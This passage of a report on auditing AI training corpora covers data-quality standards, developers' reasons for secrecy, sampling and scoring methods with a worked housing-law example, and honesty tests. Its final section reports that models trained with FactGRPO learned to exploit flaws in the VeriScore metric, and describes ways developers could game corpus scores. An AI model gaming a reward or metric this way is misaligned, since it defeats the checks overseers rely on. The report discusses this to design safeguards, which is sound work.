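Developers can also follow voluntary standards, some of which call for more information about quality. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., first released in 2018) proposes that every dataset come with answers to a set list of questions about why people made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is unsuitable for. An auditor would learn much more from a good datasheet than from the EU template, but the dataset's makers write the datasheet themselves.

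Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259, an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning, defines quality characteristics and ways to measure them. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook*, published by Japan's AI Safety Institute in May 2026, explains these characteristics with examples. The characteristics include accuracy, diversity and representativeness, but not objectivity, for which credibility and balance are the nearest substitutes. The guidebook separates balance from representativeness because the real world is often unbalanced. It also lists auditability, meaning that somebody can review how the developer collected and used the data.

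Like the statistical agencies, the guidebook judges data by their purpose and accepts that some errors will remain. But its checks can conflict when applied to web text. The guidebook gives spelling errors as an example of inaccurate data and the exclusion of minority dialects as an example of poor diversity, yet using a spelling checker to filter out inaccurate text would remove many texts in dialect. The guidebook also treats unvalidated user-generated content as a failure of credibility, which would cover most forums. It applies to all kinds of data, from text to temperature readings, and leaves readers to decide how to handle such conflicts.

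*Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, links the ISO characteristics to the AI Act, including Article 10. It could help an auditor translate a legal word such as "representative" into something measurable, but it is an overview, and the law does not require compliance with it.

### Why developers withhold data

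Developers used to disclose more about their training data. OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not of GPT-4's, and Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes such secrecy to growing competition. xAI has sued to block California's training data law, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

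This argument is plausible for the exact mix of sources, which developers spend a lot of money working out, but weaker for a general summary. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). A judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the disclosure duty still applied. In a brief supporting disclosure, the Knight Institute argues that people need this information to make informed choices about AI systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

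Developers also have reason to fear copyright suits if they disclose their sources, since authors can use the list to check whether they have a claim. Helping authors do this is one of the EU template's stated aims, so the Commission is unlikely to accept that fear as a reason not to disclose. Lawsuits can also force some disclosure, but it is not always convincing. In September 2026, a judge doubted that Meta had identified every magazine it trained on, after it named only nine issues from a 17-year period (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). These cases are also about who owns the text, not whether it is accurate.

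Privacy is a better reason not to publish a whole corpus. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, and fine-tuning data may include users' conversations. Publishing the corpus would make this information easier to find, even if the original pages had disappeared. But an auditor can count the false statements in a sample without publishing any of them.

Statistical agencies let researchers study confidential records without releasing them to the public. In the United States, researchers can apply to use these records in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. They take an oath of confidentiality and work in a secure environment, and staff check their results before release. An auditor could examine a corpus under similar rules and publish only counts, error rates and other summary figures. This would address most concerns about privacy and trade secrets, though developers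 might still worry that copyright holders would demand the findings in court.

The auditor would also need evidence that the corpus in the secure room is the one the model trained on. A developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of every file before training starts, which would make later substitutions easy to detect. The fingerprints wouldn't prove that the developer used all of those files, or only those files, so the auditor would need the training records as well. Neither the EU template nor California's law requires developers to give auditors this kind of access.

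## How could an auditor score a corpus?

An auditor with access to a corpus still has to reduce billions of documents to a few meaningful numbers. Statistical agencies have tried something similar with their own data and found it harder than they expected.

### How agencies have scored their data

Parker, Mirel and colleagues (2024) applied the US framework's eleven dimensions to three sets of health data in *Evaluating data quality for blended data using a data quality framework*. They rated a dimension "high" if the data were well documented and had few known threats, and "low" if the documentation was incomplete or nobody could reduce the threats. Some ratings were subjective even with only two levels, and there was no established scorecard to settle them. The ratings also depended on how the data would be used. A health survey linked to housing records stopped in 2019, which ruled out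 research on COVID-19, but researchers had used it to study lead in the blood of children in subsidised housing.

For a corpus, a "low" rating of this kind could mean either a known fault or missing documentation. Developers publish so little about their corpora that most would get a low rating on almost every dimension. An auditor should mark a dimension "unknown" if there is no evidence either way.

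FCSM published seven case studies in 2023. In one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics considered replacing about 4,000 petrol prices a month, which its staff collected from a sample of stations, with 6.1 million from an outside provider. The bureau added its own questions to the framework, such as how much damage an unknown bias would do and whether the data were worth their cost. It had no single measure of total error, so senior economists and statisticians made an overall judgement. They could also compare the national price index calculated from the new data with the official one, and the two stayed within 1% of each other over three and a half years.

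The bureau also graded price indexes calculated from trade records, mainly by whether they gave consistent results over ten years. About 40% were high quality, 13% marginal and 47% poor. Grading each index separately let the bureau plan to use the good ones and leave out the rest, which an overall grade for the trade records would not have allowed.

Mannshardt, Finamore and colleagues (2023), in *A Data Quality Scorecard to Assess a Data Source's Fitness for Use*, turn the framework into yes-or-no questions, such as whether key variables have the same definition in every record. They recommend that people who know the data, the subject and statistics fill in the scorecard together, and that the score apply only to a stated use. But a joint score doesn't show how much the scorers would have disagreed if they had worked separately. Singpurwalla (2023), in *Describing and Disseminating the FCSM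 Data Quality Framework*, lists having several people evaluate the same dataset as a next step.

Statistics Sweden has the longest record of scoring. *A System for Managing the Quality of Official Statistics* (Biemer, Trewin and colleagues, 2014) describes its system, ASPIRE, which began in 2011 after the government asked for yearly quality measures. Outside experts scored each product on a ten-level scale. *The ASPIRE Review 2023* (Linacre, Penneck and Reedman, 2023) concluded that the scores took more work than they were worth. Staff found it hard to choose a level if, for example, they had done everything listed for level 6 but not everything for level 4. They valued the discussions that scoring led to, however. The office cut the scale to four levels, where 3 means fit for purpose.

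ASPIRE mostly scores how well staff understand and manage each source of error, not how large the error is. An auditor who copied it would learn whether a developer has competent staff and good procedures, but not how many of the corpus's statements are false. In *A Thirteenth Application of ASPIRE for Statistics Sweden*, Carey, Linacre and colleagues (2025) also warn that the scores have an unknown margin of error, and they don't consider comparisons between products meaningful. They criticise quality reports for unsupported remarks such as "we don't think it is a problem".

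### An invented audit, step by step

Suppose a charity wants to train a model to answer tenants' questions about Scottish housing law, and asks an auditor to examine the corpus. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor first writes down the intended use, the date on which the law should be current, and the mistakes that would do the most harm, such as giving a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction.

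The next step is to draw a stratified random sample, which means dividing the corpus into parts and sampling each one separately. Here, 40% of the text comes from official and legal sites, 30% from news sites and 30% from forums and blogs. The auditor picks random positions in the text as the model will read it, so a source that the developer repeats three times is three times as likely to come up. The sample has 100 documents, divided among the three parts in proportion to their size. If the auditor wanted to take extra documents from a small but important part, such as text in Gaelic, they would have to correct for this with

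$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h,$$

where $W_h$ is part $h$'s share of the corpus and $\hat p_h$ is the error rate in its sample.

The auditor then extracts checkable claims. A forum post might say, "My landlord has to put my deposit in a scheme within 30 working days, and he can't raise the rent twice in a year." This contains two claims, and neither makes sense alone without the context that the landlord is private and the home is in Scotland. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes an automatic procedure that splits sentences into single claims, replaces pronouns with names, restores missing times and comparisons, adds context, and checks that each claim is verifiable. The extraction instructions in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) include a rule to copy each claim exactly as stated, even if it looks wrong. This rule is essential for an audit because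 a model that corrected mistakes would make the corpus look more accurate than it is.

Long documents can dominate a sample of claims. *AFCS* (2026) reports extracting 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, with a median of 18 per article but a mean of 46.7. The auditor in the example therefore takes four random claims from each document, 400 in total.

Two housing lawyers now judge every claim without seeing each other's verdicts or the name of the website. They check each claim against the law and answer "true", "false" or "can't tell". They don't check it against a web search, because a myth that many sites repeat would look well supported.

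The verdicts of two raters go into a table, with one rater's in the rows and the other's in the columns. The National Center for Education Statistics uses this layout to monitor the people who score its tests.

| | Second lawyer: true | Second lawyer: false |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: true | 370 | 6 |
| First lawyer: false | 8 | 16 |

The lawyers agree on 386 of the 400 claims, or 96.5%. That sounds excellent, but they would agree on about 89% by chance, because both call nearly everything true. Kappa, which corrects for this, is

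$$\kappa = \frac{0.965 - 0.892}{1 - 0.892} \approx 0.68.$$

At least one of the two lawyers called 30 claims false, but both called only 16 of them false. The auditor should report the whole table, because the overall agreement doesn't show how hard it was to recognise a false claim. A third lawyer examines the 14 disagreements and finds four more false claims, for a total of 20.

The estimated error rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Its margin of error at 95% confidence is

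$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 percentage points. This assumes that the claims are independent, but a careless writer may make several mistakes in one post. If errors cluster, the auditor has to multiply the margin by the square root of the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\,r,$$

where $m$ is the number of claims per document and $r$ is the correlation between errors in the same document. With a design effect of 1.23, the margin grows to 2.4 points. This value is borrowed from Ravfogel and colleagues' work on events described as not happening, and real falsehoods may cluster more. The same correlation would raise the margin to about 3.3 points if the auditor took 20 claims from each of 20 documents. It is therefore better to read a little of many documents.

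The results for each part of the corpus are more useful than the total.

| Part of the corpus | Claims | False | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official and legal sites | 160 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.3–4.4% |
| News | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 1.8–9.4% |
| Forums and blogs | 120 | 13 | 10.8% | 6.4–17.7% |

The simple formula is unreliable when there are very few errors, and would give the official sites a lower limit below zero. The table uses Wilson's interval, which avoids this problem but ignores clustering.

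Undecided claims can add more uncertainty than sampling error does. If the lawyers had been unable to judge a further 36 claims, the error rate could be anywhere from 4.6%, if all of those were true, to 12.8%, if all were false. The auditor should report this range rather than drop the undecided claims.

Finally, the auditor lists the threats to each dimension and the drawbacks of each remedy. Deleting the forums and blogs would cut the sample's error rate to 2.5%, but it would also remove problems that only tenants describe and much of the informal language they will use in their questions. Labelling the forums would keep both, though the model would still learn some of the forums' mistakes. The charity has to make this choice, and the auditor records it with the reasons.

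### Can a model do the rating?

Two lawyers can judge 400 claims but not four million, so an auditor will be tempted to use a language model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which one model extracts claims and another searches the web and marks each claim "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".

Automatic raters make errors at every step. According to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), splitting text into claims can add or lose claims, and supplying context can introduce information that the source doesn't support. The paper's small checking model was right on 83.1% of human-labelled biographical claims, and GPT-4o was right on 84.3%. Extraction can also miss many facts in some types of text. In lists and tables, the procedure in *AFCS* found 82.4% of the facts, but a simpler one found only 48.7%.

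An accuracy of 84% is much too low for measuring an error rate of 5%. Suppose the model judges true and false claims equally well. It will correctly flag 84% of the false claims, but also 16% of the far more numerous true ones:

$$0.05 \times 0.84 + 0.95 \times 0.16 = 0.194.$$

The model would flag 19.4% of the claims as false. The auditor can correct for this if the model's error rates are known, but a small mistake in those rates can change the result a lot. If the auditor believed that the model wrongly flagged 18% of true claims, when it actually flagged 16%, the corrected estimate of the share of false claims would be 2.1% instead of 5%.

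Such a model is more useful for finding errors than for counting them. About 22% of the claims it flags are false, so a lawyer who reads only those will find errors more than four times as fast as one who reads at random. The auditor can use these errors to work out what is wrong with the corpus, and use the random sample to estimate how common errors are.

The score also depends on which source the model checks claims against. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the biographical claims that web pages supported. An auditor who counted every claim missing from Wikipedia as false would penalise a corpus for covering obscure subjects.

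An auditor should test a model on claims from the corpus before using it as a rater, because accuracy on a public test can mislead. Two-thirds of the claims in one set in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66%. In the housing corpus, a program that always answered "true" would score 95% without finding a single error.

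### Measuring the other dimensions

Each dimension needs its own measure, and every measure misses something.

| Dimension | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of claims that are false, and how often each false claim recurs in the corpus | Misleading omissions, and mistakes that the raters share |
| Diversity | Effective number of topics, and the Vendi score with its similarity function | Whether the varied text is true |
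| Representativeness | Each group's share of the text divided by its share of the target population | Groups that nobody can identify from text, and whether the text portrays them well |
| Objectivity | Which side the false claims favour, and how often the filters remove text from each side | True statements that somebody selected to mislead |
| Timeliness | Share of claims that used to be true but are now out of date | Recent changes that no document mentions |
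| Repetition of facts | Share of sampled facts that appear nowhere else in the corpus | Other mentions in different words |
| Security | Share of harmless test pages, planted in the raw crawl, that get through the filters | Attacks that don't resemble the test pages |
| Documentation | Share of the scorecard's yes-or-no questions that the developer can answer with evidence | Whether the data are any good |

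In the housing example, the auditor would check whether the 20 false claims favour landlords or tenants. If 15 favoured landlords, the corpus would probably be biased as well as inaccurate, although the sample is too small to measure how biased. The auditor would also search the whole corpus for each false claim, because repeated errors are likely to do the most harm.

These measures need intervals too. For most of them, the auditor can draw documents from the sample at random, with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Each draw should take whole documents, so that the interval allows for clustering within them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* goes further by grouping variants of the same claim into families and resampling whole families.

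The number of documents also affects the estimate of diversity, because small samples miss rare topics. If there are 50 topics and $n$ documents, the entropy comes out too low by roughly

$$\frac{50 - 1}{2n}.$$

With 100 documents that is about 0.25, which makes the estimated effective number of topics about a fifth too small. Sorting documents by topic takes little work, so the auditor can use 10,000 documents for this measure even though the lawyers read only 100.

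### One score or a profile?

Suppose the charity has to choose between two corpora. The lawyers checked Corpus A, so it scores 95 for accuracy. It scores 40 for diversity because its effective number of topics is 20, out of the 50 kinds of problem that tenants take to advice centres. Corpus B has many more forum posts, and scores 88 for accuracy and 80 for diversity.

If accuracy gets a weight $w$ and diversity gets the rest, A has the higher average when

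$$95w + 40(1-w) > 88w + 80(1-w),$$

which means that $w$ must be greater than $40/47$, or about 85%. With equal weights, B wins by 84 to 67.5. With 90% of the weight on accuracy, A wins by 89.5 to 87.2.

The 85% threshold also depends on the scales. Nobody would use a corpus in which most claims were false, so the auditor might reasonably let the accuracy score run from 0 at 80% true claims to 100 at perfect accuracy. A would then score 75 and B 40, and A would win with only 54% of the weight on accuracy. Changing the scale therefore reverses the ranking for every weight between 54% and 85%.

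Sampling error makes the comparison even less certain. If the auditor checked 400 claims from each corpus, the seven-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.8 points. On the original scale, the threshold could be between 79% and 93%.

A profile reports each dimension separately, so it doesn't hide these choices. It can also reveal a better option than picking A or B. For example, if most of B's errors come from a few forums, the charity could add the rest of B to A. Carey and colleagues publish ASPIRE's results similarly, in a table with a row for each source of error and a column for each aspect of how staff manage it.

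There is a reasonable case for a single score, though. A buyer comparing ten corpora has to rank them, and will weight the dimensions even without writing the weights down. Publishing the weights lets other people dispute them. A profile also makes it easy for a developer to advertise its corpus's best dimension and ignore the others. Linacre and colleagues found that nobody who used ASPIRE's results had asked for numerical scores, but those users wanted to improve one office's statistics and weren't choosing between competing products.

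The best compromise is probably to set a minimum score for each dimension, publish all the scores, and rank only the corpora that meet every minimum. An auditor who calculates a weighted average should also report the weight at which the ranking changes. The charity may find it easier to decide whether accuracy deserves more than 85% of the weight than to choose an exact number.

### Checking that the score predicts behaviour

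A precise score is of little use if models trained on high-scoring corpora are no more honest than models trained on low-scoring ones. Researchers could check this by training small models on versions of a corpus that differ mainly on one dimension. They would need several models and snapshots per version, since a difference between two versions means little if models trained on the same version differ just as much.

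They would also need many versions. With only eight, a rank correlation between the score and honesty would have to exceed about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

An honesty test should also take account of what was in the corpus, so that a better informed model isn't mistaken for a more honest one. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, built such a test for Pythia, whose pretraining data are public. They checked whether the answers to trivia questions were in the data. For each question, a program first searched for documents that contained both the answer and the question's key names. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then checked whether any of up to 100 such documents answered the question. If none did, the program compared embeddings to find the ten most similar passages, and Llama checked those too.

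A model passes a question if it gives the right answer when the data contain it and outputs "I don't know" when they don't. An earlier method classed a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that the data contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions this method classed as unanswerable.

They then tested a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. After ordinary fine-tuning to answer or decline, about 39% of the answers it gave were right. This rose to 63% when they let it search its own pretraining data and trained it to recognise whether a document answered the question. Pythia gave its answers almost the same probabilities whether or not the data contained the answer, so these probabilities were a poor guide to when it should decline.

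The test measures honesty imperfectly. A model may have read a fact once without learning it, in which case "I don't know" is honest but counts as a failure. A wrong answer is also honest by MASK's definition if the model believes it. Only 594 of the 11,266 test questions are unanswerable, so the overall score depends mostly on accuracy. An auditor should report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

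The figure of 94.7% may be too high, because a single wrong "yes" from Llama is enough to class a question as answerable. Llama agreed with human judges on 82.8% of the documents, while the judges agreed with one another on 89.5%. If Llama had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each irrelevant document, independently of the others, it would accept at least one of 110 such documents about two-thirds of the time.

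Even a carefully chosen benchmark can be wrong. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared its official price indexes with indexes built from trade records, it noted that the official index might sometimes be worse because its sample was unrepresentative. If a corpus scores well but a model trained on it does badly on an honesty test, the auditor should check both the test and the corpus score.

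### When developers aim for the score

Once a score affects sales or regulation, developers will try to raise it, and the easiest way may not improve the corpus. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a similar problem with VeriScore, an automatic measure of factual accuracy. VeriScore treated bare song titles as supported claims and gave credit for repeated and irrelevant claims. Models trained with FactGRPO, a method that used such scores as its reward, learned to exploit these flaws.

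A developer could also lower a corpus's error rate without removing any errors. Suppose the corpus contains a million claims, of which 50,000 are false. Adding a million trivial truths, such as "Glasgow is a city", would cut the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. The auditor can guard against this by also reporting the number of false claims, and by counting only claims that matter for the stated use.

A developer might also filter the corpus with the same model that the auditor uses as a rater. If the 84% accurate model from the earlier example deletes every claim it labels false, it will then give the corpus a perfect score, even though about 1% of the remaining claims will be false ones that it can't recognise. The filter will also have removed 16% of the true claims, perhaps including much text in dialect. Human raters would notice the remaining errors, but only a comparison with the unfiltered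 text would reveal the missing true claims.

The auditor should therefore publish the method but keep the sample secret, and draw it only after the developer has deposited the corpus. The raters should change from one audit to the next and shouldn't include any model that the developer has used for filtering. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept collecting some petrol prices in the old way after it switched to the new source, partly to check quality. An auditor could similarly have people judge a small random sample in every audit, however good the automatic raters become.
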